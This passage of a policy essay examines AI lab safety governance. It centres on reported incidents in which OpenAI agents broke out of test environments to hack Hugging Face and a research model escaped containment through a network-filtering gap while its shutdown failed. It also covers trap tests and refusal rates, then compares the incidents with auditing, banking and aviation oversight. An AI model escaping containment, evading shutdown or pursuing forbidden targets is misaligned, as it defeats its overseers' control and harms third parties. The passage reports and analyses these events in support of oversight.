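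OpenAI disputes the overall account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the company takes every safety report seriously and has dedicated channels for raising concerns, but also that it needed to improve faster (杨, 2026, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*). Both sides could be describing the same emails, because a company can read the reports it receives through a dedicated channel and still not act on them.

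The Times also reported that independent security researchers said they had found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed its computer code and ChatGPT users' conversations. They said OpenAI initially disregarded their warnings. Pusateri said the company acts immediately on such reports. Neither side's account in the press includes dated copies of the researchers' messages and of the fixes, which would settle the dispute.

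According to 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), employees told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Sam Altman was not deeply involved. Such decisions are an obvious part of Stuckey's job, but Brockman, as president, also has to care about how fast the company ships.

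#### What OpenAI changed

The most useful change is that responders are now supposed to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, someone would have had to argue for stopping the test. The new rule makes pausing the default when nobody is sure, which should make it easier for a junior engineer to act in the middle of the night. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on which concerns staff must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may approve a restart.

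The Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee reviewed the investigation and the repairs, so directors had a role after the incident. They could have had one in June only if someone had thought an odd message board was worth raising with them, and the on-call staff evidently did not.

*OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem* points out an inconsistency in how OpenAI describes its own lapse. OpenAI wrote in its blog post that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report it wrote only that they "could have". The difference may be an accident of drafting, but it could matter a good deal in a negligence lawsuit.

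#### Prosecutors and outside investigators

The California Attorney General's office filed such a lawsuit in November. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", arguing that OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The state alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs of escape in the preceding weeks, and it blames OpenAI's internal culture. The lawsuit also accuses OpenAI of making deceptive safety claims to the public, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

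These are allegations, and the two sides disagree about which company informed the other. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says that its own alert on 19 July led staff to the agents, and that it informed Hugging Face. Hugging Face had publicly announced the attack on 16 July, before either company is said to have informed the other, so OpenAI already knew about the attack but not that its agents were responsible.

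The suit may produce better evidence than any post-mortem, because a court can order a company to hand over emails and make its managers testify under oath. Alabama's attorney general had already subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). If the judge lets the California case proceed, outsiders may learn who knew about the message board in May and why they kept it to themselves.

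OpenAI let three independent investigators spend six days at the company. Two were from METR, the evaluation non-profit, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. This was much better access than METR had in its documents-only review of gpt-oss-120b. However, the investigators had come to study why the agents behaved as they did, not to examine the managers' behavior.

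METR has since called for fuller investigations after incidents like this one. Investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete records of what the agents did, search the training data and interview staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The interviews matter most for questions about company structure, because server logs record when an alert arrived, but only the person on call can explain why it didn't seem urgent.

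### The Astra pauses

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model then in development. Critical is the top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which a model reaches if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, according to *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

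Eleven days later the company disclosed a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model earns rewards for good results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the early results on Astra, and mentions great cost and delays to research. The new monitoring alone uses about a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

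On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). It had restarted the big training run on 28 August and considered Astra's safeguards sufficient for a release. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests designed to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps based on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, pursued the forbidden targets in 56 per cent of these tests, while Astra never did.

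OpenAI's delay of Astra is the best public example of a frontier safety framework affecting what a company did. OpenAI had written down the threshold in advance, its staff measured a model against it, and work stopped before anyone had proved that Astra was dangerous. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first time a leading developer has publicly slowed a model because of hacking risks.

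It is less clear how much credit the framework deserves. The two-week pause followed a break-in that had embarrassed the company worldwide, and several state attorneys general were watching. OpenAI might have paused anyway, or it might have read the Astra results more generously had it faced less scrutiny that summer. OpenAI also promises in the framework to "halt further development" at the Critical level, but in practice it stopped only the work that fell short of its new security rules and continued the rest. That may be the more sensible policy, but it lets the company decide how much work it has to stop.

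OpenAI doesn't say in any of these three announcements whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the pause, whether executives had to be persuaded, or whether the board committee used its power to delay a release. The case therefore shows that OpenAI can pause, but not which part of its structure was responsible.

*“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports online suspicions that OpenAI's pause was marketing, or a respectable excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders can't easily tell whether these suspicions are right, and they couldn't check whether the repairs were finished when OpenAI said they were. The article also notes that investors were unhappy with OpenAI at the time. The company's revenue had grown by 18 per cent in a quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. On balance, this makes the pause look more sincere,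 because a company in that position has little reason to invent delays to its next product.

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run resumed, an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment through a gap in its network filtering. OpenAI's means of shutting the model down had failed, and the company again paused training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). A rule that responders must pause a dangerous activity within 30 minutes depends on a working shutdown mechanism.

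At the end of September OpenAI also held back a release, GPT-6.1 Astra. 凤凰网 describes it as cancelled, while 杨 describes it as paused. OpenAI has since released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, to the public. Within about two months, OpenAI had twice stopped training and once withheld a model that was nearly ready. The delays were expensive, and companies without such rules would have found it easier to press on, though a sceptic would say that it took two escapes to prompt these decisions.

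### How long safety teams last

Every structure in these cases depends on people who are still there when the next alert arrives. Safety teams have often turned out to be short-lived:

| Team | What it did | Dissolved | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Ethics and Society | Helped product designers apply the company's AI principles | March 2023 | Layoffs; the Office of Responsible AI continued |
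| Meta, Responsible AI | Looked for harms such as bias in the company's AI | November 2023 | Most staff moved to the generative AI group |
| OpenAI, Superalignment | Studied how to control future AI systems | May 2024 | Other research groups absorbed it |
| OpenAI, AGI Readiness | Advised on whether the company and the world were ready for very capable AI | October 2024 | Staff moved to other teams |
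| OpenAI, Preparedness | Monitored catastrophic risks | August 2026 | Other groups took over its duties |

The newsletter Platformer first reported that Microsoft had laid off the last members of its Ethics and Society team, which had already shrunk from about 30 people to about seven. Microsoft replied that it was still investing in responsible AI and employed people on it elsewhere. It did still have the Office of Responsible AI, which wrote rules and reviewed sensitive cases. But that office was more separate from product development than the Ethics and Society team, which had worked with designers on particular products.

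The Information reported that Meta moved most of its responsible-AI staff into the group building generative AI products. Supporters of embedded testing could welcome the move, but it meant that the same managers would judge both the staff and the product. Less than two years later, Reuters uncovered Meta's rules for its chatbots. Nobody has shown that the old team would have seen those rules, let alone stopped them.

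The most discouraging case is Superalignment, a team that OpenAI announced in July 2023 and promised a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted ten months. Jan Leike, one of its two leaders, resigned and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power for its research. Although the promise was unusually concrete, the team still depended on the goodwill of the people allocating the machines. Auditors' standards have the board approve the audit function's budget to prevent this kind of dependence.

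When a company dissolves a team, it usually says that the work will continue, and often it does. A less visible loss is that staff who notice odd behaviour may no longer know whom to tell, because the person they used to report it to has a different job. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that they lost their contacts in every reorganisation. OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in August 2026, while it was also rating Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rewriting its rules on who must respond to an alert. The new arrangement may turn out better, but it was a risky time to hand over responsibilities.

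This list exaggerates how unstable safety teams are, because journalists write about a team when it closes. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI dates from 2019 and has lasted longer than several of the teams above. Nobody seems to have compared how long safety units last with how long other teams last at the same companies, such as marketing or research teams, which also reorganise often.

### The dismissals of October 2026

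On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said its investigation had found that they broke its rules on sensitive information. It said the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

The three reject this explanation, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). They accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was part of his job. In a joint letter, the researchers worried that how OpenAI had talked about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

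The two accounts are partly compatible. An AI developer needs rules about what its staff tell outsiders, particularly when a leaked security flaw could help an attacker. But staff who work with an outside evaluator have to share things the company would rather keep private, or the evaluation is worthless. An employee could break a real rule while doing what the evaluator needed. An outsider judging whether the dismissal was fair would want to see the rule, the messages and how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule. OpenAI has not published these.

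Whoever is right, the effect on colleagues could be the same. Suppose a researcher knows something that METR ought to hear but isn't sure the rules permit sharing it. Before October, the researcher might have sent the message and apologised later if necessary. Now it would be natural to ask a lawyer first or leave the information out. That makes findings less likely to be reported, even if every manager involved acted in good faith.

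OpenAI could limit the damage by publishing rules on what its staff may tell evaluators without permission. It could also have a body outside management, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, review the dismissals and publish the result. The researchers' complaint is partly about the executives who dismissed them, so those executives are badly placed to settle it. An internal audit function of the kind Schuett proposed could also have heard the dispute before it reached the newspapers.

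### Which decisions become public

People outside these companies learned about the Hugging Face break-in because it had a victim, about Meta's rules because someone leaked them, and about GPT-4o's flattery because ordinary users saw it. When a red team persuades a product manager to delay a launch by three weeks, no one outside the company knows about the delay.

Counting failures is a poor way to compare companies because it leaves out the flaws that testers caught. Suppose that testers at one company catch 16 of 20 serious flaws, and testers at another catch 2 of 6. The first company's testers are far better, catching 80 per cent of the flaws compared with 33 per cent. But each company has let four flaws through, so newspaper readers would see the same number of failures at both.

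Successes become public when a company chooses to announce them, as OpenAI did with Astra, and companies will prefer to announce pauses that make them look responsible. They have less reason to publicise a pause that revealed a quarrel between safety staff and executives, although such a pause would be much better evidence of whether the safety staff had any power.

Comparing the companies directly doesn't show much more about which structure works best. Sabin reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing, and 凤凰网 adds Google to the list. These companies organise safety in different ways and had the same kind of accident, so none of their structures was enough to prevent it. Ranking the structures would require knowing how many risky tests each company ran, how capable its models were and how hard it looked for escapes, since a company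 that monitors its agents badly will have fewer incidents to disclose. There is also no company to compare with OpenAI that had the same models and deadlines in July 2026 but a separate team with the right to stop a test.

Hindsight also distorts accounts of individual incidents. Anyone reading about the 27 June alert already knows what happened in July. The engineer on call had probably seen many alerts that led to nothing serious, and a company that stopped work for every one could not finish its tests. Whether the engineer was careless depends partly on how many similar alerts were harmless, but OpenAI's timeline includes only the ones that mattered.

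A regulator or auditor could avoid much of this problem by choosing launches at random, including routine ones, and asking the same questions about each: what the testers found, who heard about it, who decided, and what changed. Examining twenty ordinary launches this way would probably reveal more about a company's safety unit than examining its worst week. The companies already have most of the records, but they would need to let an outsider choose which launches to examine.

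## Experiments, bank data and accident inquiries from outside AI

The best evidence on whether separating testers changes outcomes comes from pollution control, psychology laboratories, banking, spaceflight and aviation, because nobody has yet randomly assigned AI companies to separate their testers or embed them. Economists have tried something close to random inspection on factories in India.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

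Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, measures what the plant releases into the air and water, and reports to the plant and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the rules limited an audit firm to three years in a row with the same plant and let the regulator strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports.

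*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these safeguards achieved little. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports useless and barely read them. Industry even went to court to get the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator never followed up on them.

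The researchers and the regulator then ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report contained.
- Staff from engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20 per cent of the measurements.
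- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also repeated measurements at a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare what auditors had reported with what was coming out of the chimney. These are the results for airborne particles, where "just under" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit:

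| Share of particle readings | Auditors | Repeat measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules, within the limit | 93% | 41% |
| Old rules, just under the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New rules, just under the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old rules tended to report readings that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of their readings falsely put a plant within the limit. The new rules reduced that to about 5 per cent.

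Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it worked under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come from hiring more honest auditors. This result supports the premise that rewards affect what testers report, and suggests a company can't solve the problem just by choosing honest testers.

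#### What happened to the pollution

Duflo and colleagues also measured emissions about six months after the last audits, whereas many studies of auditing examine only the reports. Pollution at plants under the new rules was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance.

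The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they were the most likely to be penalised if their pollution was reported honestly. When the regulator's own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the plant or cut off its electricity over 70 per cent of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time.

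The size of the average improvement is less certain than the change in reporting, because part of it comes from a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the improvement to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had long records of violations and other high readings.

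The experiment also can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. Reported pollution rose sharply when auditors' accuracy bonuses began, so pay probably had its own effect, but the researchers didn't randomise the timing. They think the changes depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a reputation for leniency remains valuable even with some repeat measurements. Without any repeat measurements, an auditor can take a higher fee and keep inventing numbers.

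That reasoning counts against companies adopting only one part of a separation scheme. A red team with its own budget but no one checking its work would have only part of the arrangement the Gujarat auditors worked under.

The researchers tentatively put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300. The regulator was convinced, approving a revised scheme in 2012 and introducing it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped to fund the research. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the new guidelines require auditors to be assigned at random. But the trial lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people who repeat the measurements might eventually collude with the auditors.

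#### Could AI auditing work the same way?

The way plants hired auditors is the part of the Gujarat study that applies most directly to AI. The published White House commitments don't stop an AI company from choosing and paying its own outside auditor, as Gujarat's plants did before the experiment. The companies could instead pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

Yearly random assignment would be awkward, because few firms can audit a frontier developer and each would need time to learn its systems. For financial audits, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has a lot to learn about the client. An audit firm could serve one AI developer for three years and then be assigned to another.

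Repeating the measurements would be harder. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so two competent people testing the same chimney should get similar results. Two competent red teams may find quite different flaws in the same chatbot, so a flaw that only the second team finds doesn't prove that the first team hid it. A checker could still repeat the attacks in the first team's report, retest the fixes and compare the report with the logs of what the team tried. That would catch invented or softened findings, but it wouldn't catch a team that made little effort to find flaws.

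AI developers also rarely face a regulator that can cut off their electricity. Without a comparable penalty, their reports might become more honest while their products stay the same.

Gujarat's auditors were outside contractors, whereas most red teams are employees. The closest evidence on employees is a 2011 study by Griffin and Tang, which Duflo and colleagues cite. At one credit rating agency, an internal surveillance team judged complex debt products more accurately than the ratings team, which was closer to the business. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the agency, so an in-house unit can evidently see things that colleagues closer to the business miss or choose to ignore. But the study covered only one agency, and the surveillance team's better judgement didn't stop the original ratings from going out.

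### Genuine dissenters and devil's advocates

An easier way to get criticism is to ask someone in the meeting to argue against the launch. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that such devil's advocates work, and she and colleagues at Berkeley compared them with people who really disagreed. She describes two of the experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018).

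In the earlier experiment, four people sat at a table behind partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, in steps of $75,000. Everyone favoured a low award, under $150,000. The messages each participant saw were scripted. Two of the other members always agreed with the participant. Depending on the version, the third also agreed, sincerely argued for a high award, or did so because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate made identical arguments.

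Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly came up with more reasons to support their original view. A company that appoints a devil's advocate to make its executives less sure of themselves could therefore get the opposite result.

The later experiment used a management problem and tested three kinds of devil's advocate. The group knew that one agreed with the majority and that another believed the case they were making, but didn't know what the third believed. None of the three led participants to propose more or better solutions, but a dissenter who hadn't been assigned the role did. The sincere devil's advocate held the same view as this dissenter and used the same words.

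Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey found something similar when they studied how groups search for information. They formed groups of three whose members either all preferred the same option or disagreed. Real disagreement did more than a devil's advocate to keep groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preference. But a devil's advocate did help some groups in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, by Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey. They studied groups deciding whether to keep putting money into a losing course of action, and the devil's advocate helped those whose members already disagreed. Perhaps the role made people feel free to voice doubts they already had.

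These results are most relevant to red teams that argue, such as those Janssen proposes for challenging a company's AI strategy. Nemeth suspects that red teams that compete in debate suffer from the same lack of authenticity, though neither of her experiments tested one. A red team that attacks software has an advantage because it can produce evidence that a product manager can't dismiss as play-acting, such as the phone company tester's transcript containing the late father's address.

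The experiments are more relevant when the evidence is a matter of judgement, such as the unease OpenAI's testers felt about GPT-4o. Nemeth measured people's thoughts and proposed solutions, but not whether groups changed a costly decision. Her participants also had no launch date to meet, so sincere dissent may make people think harder without leading them to delay a launch.

The findings don't clearly favour a separate red team either. Executives may come to see a department whose job is to find fault as a permanent devil's advocate, and discount its warnings. An engineer from the product team who voices worry about the launch might have more effect because nobody expects it. This is a guess, since none of these experiments compared the two, but a company could easily invite the most worried tester to the release review instead of having a manager summarise the concern.

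### Banks with strong risk officers

Banks are the closest large-scale parallel to AI companies. They have employed risk officers and had board risk committees for years, and the financial crisis of 2007–08 tested all of them at once. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, collected information from the annual reports and shareholder filings of 72 listed American bank holding companies, which together held 78 per cent of the US banking system's assets at the end of 2007.

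They combined this information into an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. One version, in Ellul and Yerramilli's appendix, has seven components, including whether the bank had a chief risk officer, how senior that person was, how experienced and active the risk committee was, and whether risk staff reported to the board. A bank whose risk officer was among its top executives would therefore score higher than one whose risk officer was less senior.

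Their main outcome was tail risk, the danger of very large losses. They measured it as the average loss on a bank's shares over the worst 5 per cent of trading days in each year, about 12 days. Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk in the two crisis years. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits relative to their assets and better share returns.

Well-run banks may do everything better, including risk management, so Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself between 1995 and 2010. This removes any difference between banks that stays constant over time. A bank's tail risk was lower in years that followed a higher index. They also cite a 2009 study of mortgage lenders, in which Keys and colleagues found that borrowers defaulted less often where the risk manager earned a larger share of the pay going to the five best-paid executives.

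Banks could still have become more cautious and strengthened their risk departments at the same time. Ellul and Yerramilli ran further statistical tests for this and concluded that it couldn't entirely explain the results, but they concede that the two explanations are very difficult to tell apart.

They found that banks with high tail risk during the Russian financial crisis of 1998 had weaker risk management than other banks over the next eleven years, and didn't improve it any faster. AI companies, too, may not strengthen their safety units after an incident unless somebody makes them.

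### Does it matter whom the risk officer reports to?

*Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) compares banks' performance according to whom their chief risk officer reported to. Of the 372 North American banks with governance data, only 85, mostly larger ones, published enough detail to show this. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had significantly better share returns and return on equity. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did significantly worse than the others.

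This is the most direct evidence from any industry covered here that it matters whom a risk officer reports to. The familiar explanation is that a risk officer who reports to a chief executive intent on growth will find it hard to object.

Most of Aebi and colleagues' other measures of risk governance had no clear relation to performance. The number of directors on the risk committee and the share who were independent made no measurable difference. Having more independent directors on the full board was, if anything, associated with worse performance. The paper also describes earlier research by Minton and colleagues, who found that American banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk. These banks did better than others before the crisis and worse during it.

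That should worry supporters of Fan and Nguyen's proposal for AI safety committees made up of experts. Financial experts may have understood the risks and still wanted the bank to take them, because shareholders were asking for higher profits. A director can be independent of management without being independent of investors. The rule that OpenAI's directors may consider only its mission in safety decisions at least addresses pressure from investors, which an expertise requirement doesn't.

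The result about reporting lines calls for some caution because the sample was small and banks chose their own reporting lines. A board that insists on hearing directly from the risk officer probably makes other demands too, and Aebi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no statistical way to rule out that these explain the result. One of them worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland and so had an interest in showing that risk managers matter, though the analysis could still be right.

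They also measured shareholders' money rather than harm to the public. A powerful risk officer might have cost shareholders money in the boom years and saved it only in the crash. At an AI company, the public can suffer harm without any loss to shareholders. If a model helps a criminal break into hospitals, most of the damage falls on people who own no shares in its developer.

### When the law required risk committees

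The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required bank holding companies with more than $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee, and those with more than $50 billion to also have a chief risk officer. Because the law forced some banks to adopt these structures, researchers could test their effects more reliably than by comparing banks that had made their own choices.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, compared how risk changed at banks that the law required to adopt the new structures with how it changed at banks that were exempt (difference-in-differences). They also compared banks just above each threshold with banks just below it (regression discontinuity). A bank with $10.5 billion in assets should resemble one with $9.5 billion in most respects, except that the law requires only the larger bank to have a committee. Neither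 method produced any evidence that a risk committee or a chief risk officer affected a bank's risk.

Banks did become safer after the law passed, according to an earlier version of the study, *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (2019). They also paid more attention to risk, but Drexel LeBow, the business school of one of the researchers, adds in a summary that this was unrelated to the requirements for committees and risk officers. Anyone who only compared banks before and after the law would therefore have credited the committees with an improvement that probably had other causes. AI companies could make the same mistake in 2027 if incidents fall after they set up the bodies that the White House accord requires.

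In *Why do bank boards have risk committees?* (2021), Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues also found that setting up a risk committee didn't reduce a bank's risk on average. But many large, complex banks had set one up before the law required it, which suggests that the banks found it useful. In the researchers' theory, a committee can be valuable to shareholders even if the bank takes as much risk as before, for instance by making sure that the bank's controls suit the risks it has chosen to take. The researchers disclose in a 2022 version that one of them chairs the board of a bank and another consults for financial institutions.

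If the theory is right, a good risk committee would help a company carry out its policy on AI risk, even a reckless one. The public has an interest in what that policy is, but a committee that serves shareholders has no particular reason to change it.

#### Why the studies disagree

The most likely reason is that careful banks both take fewer risks and build stronger risk departments. Suppose there are ten careful banks, which lose 2 per cent on a bad day, and ten reckless banks, which lose 4 per cent, and that risk departments make no difference to either. Eight of the careful banks have a strong department, but only two of the reckless banks do. The banks with strong departments then lose an average of 2.4 per cent, and the rest lose 3.6 per cent, so the departments appear to cut losses by a third even though they have no effect. A law forcing the reckless banks to set up strong departments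 would leave their losses at 4 per cent.

This can't be the whole explanation, because Ellul and Yerramilli also compared each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of a bank having always been careful. A bank's appetite for risk could still explain the result only if it changed along with the risk department, perhaps because a new chief executive arrived.

The studies also measured different things. Ellul and Yerramilli's index is higher for banks with senior, experienced risk staff, and Aebi and colleagues found a difference for the reporting line but for little else. Dodd-Frank required banks to have a risk committee and a risk officer. The rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) also requires the committee to report directly to the board, meet at least four times a year, record its decisions, receive the chief risk officer's report at least quarterly and include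 a member with experience of managing risk. A bank could do all this and still ignore the committee. The results are compatible if strong risk officers reduce risk but regulators can't produce them just by requiring banks to have a risk officer.

The comparisons around the thresholds are also weak evidence about the biggest banks. Many of them already had a committee, and a bank with $10 billion in assets may be simple enough for its directors to understand without one. Regulators may also have pressed all banks to be more careful after 2010. If smaller banks improved too, a comparison with them would understate any effect the committees had. There was no crash on the scale of 2008 in the years after the law passed, so there was little chance to observe whether a committee would prevent a disaster.

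The earlier studies are better evidence on what strong risk management looks like where it exists. The Dodd-Frank studies are more useful for judging what happens when a government requires a committee, so they are more relevant to the board committees that AI companies have promised the White House.

How boards use the information may matter more than which committee receives it. *Risk governance*, a Cranfield University study of American bank holding companies, found that those whose boards had adopted practices for setting the bank's risk appetite performed better. It also found an association between these practices and tail risk. The banks chose whether to adopt the practices, so the study has the same weakness as the older ones. Still, the other results are more consistent with the idea that boards' use of information matters than with the idea that committees reduce risk simply by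 meeting.

JPMorgan Chase, the usual warning against relying on formal risk structures, had both a board risk committee and a chief risk officer in 2012 when its London investment office lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy (Bank Director, *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?*, 2012). The loss shows that having both isn't enough, but one case at one bank doesn't prove much more, since nobody knows how many bad trades the same people stopped.

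All the bank studies had more data to work with than researchers studying AI companies do. Every listed bank has a daily share price and publishes its bad loans each quarter, and there are hundreds of banks to compare. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, too few for a study like Ellul and Yerramilli's even if they all counted incidents the same way.

### The Columbia inquiry

Accident inquiries can't estimate average effects, but investigators with legal powers can find out who knew what in far more detail than a statistical study provides. NASA's loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* is especially relevant because the agency already had a safety organisation.

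The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch. Engineers saw the strike on film the next day and wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers didn't get them. In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisational culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

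NASA had safety offices, but the shuttle programme, which had a schedule to keep, also funded the shuttle's safety staff. In meetings, programme staff had more data and analysts than the safety staff did. Engineers worried about the foam had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when the programme should have had to prove it was safe. The intern whom Ali and colleagues interviewed had the same problem with a harmful product feature, on a much smaller scale.

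The inquiry into the *Challenger* disaster of 1986 had already called for a safety office with authority across the agency. NASA created one at its headquarters, but the programmes continued to pay for much of the safety work that was supposed to check them. Seventeen years later, another board again recommended real independence for safety oversight.

The Columbia board wanted an independent technical authority, funded directly by headquarters, with no responsibility for the programme's schedule or cost. The authority would set technical standards, have sole power to grant exceptions to them, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch.

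This supports only part of the case for separation. The board wanted to take technical judgement away from people with a launch date to meet, but it was content for one body to write the standards and check whether the shuttle met them. Naver's AI Safety Center also both sets rules and carries out checks. The board would probably have objected if the Center's budget depended on the services it examines.

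The power to grant exceptions is the easiest part for an AI company to copy. Under the system proposed for NASA, the phone company's head of consumer products would need a signature from someone whose bonus didn't depend on the launch before accepting a high-severity flaw. But exceptions are harder to recognise at an AI company. A shuttle has thousands of written technical requirements, and an exception breaks one of them. GPT-4o's flattery broke no such requirement, because OpenAI had no test for it.

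### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf.

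Delegation is done for the same reasons as embedded testing. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft better than government staff could, and the FAA didn't have enough people to do everything itself. But the employees doing the delegated work represented the regulator while Boeing paid their salaries. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of those who responded reported undue pressure. In its final report, published in September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives found cases in which these employees knew of a safety problem and didn't tell the FAA.

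Separate staff didn't always do better. The committee also described cases in which the FAA's own specialists objected and their managers sided with Boeing. Those specialists had a different employer and legal backing, but they still needed a boss willing to hold up a major manufacturer. In terms of the earlier formula, the embedded staff failed to report, while managers disregarded the separate staff's reports.

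Boeing also made MCAS considerably more powerful during development. Key FAA officials didn't realise this, so they approved the aircraft with a partly outdated understanding of the system. AI products change even more often, so approvals of them go out of date sooner.

The remedy is hard to apply to AI. Boeing spent years developing the MAX under detailed certification rules, and regulators could ground every plane after the crashes. A frontier model may be on sale within months, and if the developer has published its weights, nobody can recall the copies. An AI company that wants an outsider to catch a late change has to share the change log before launch, because it may be impossible to withdraw the model afterwards.
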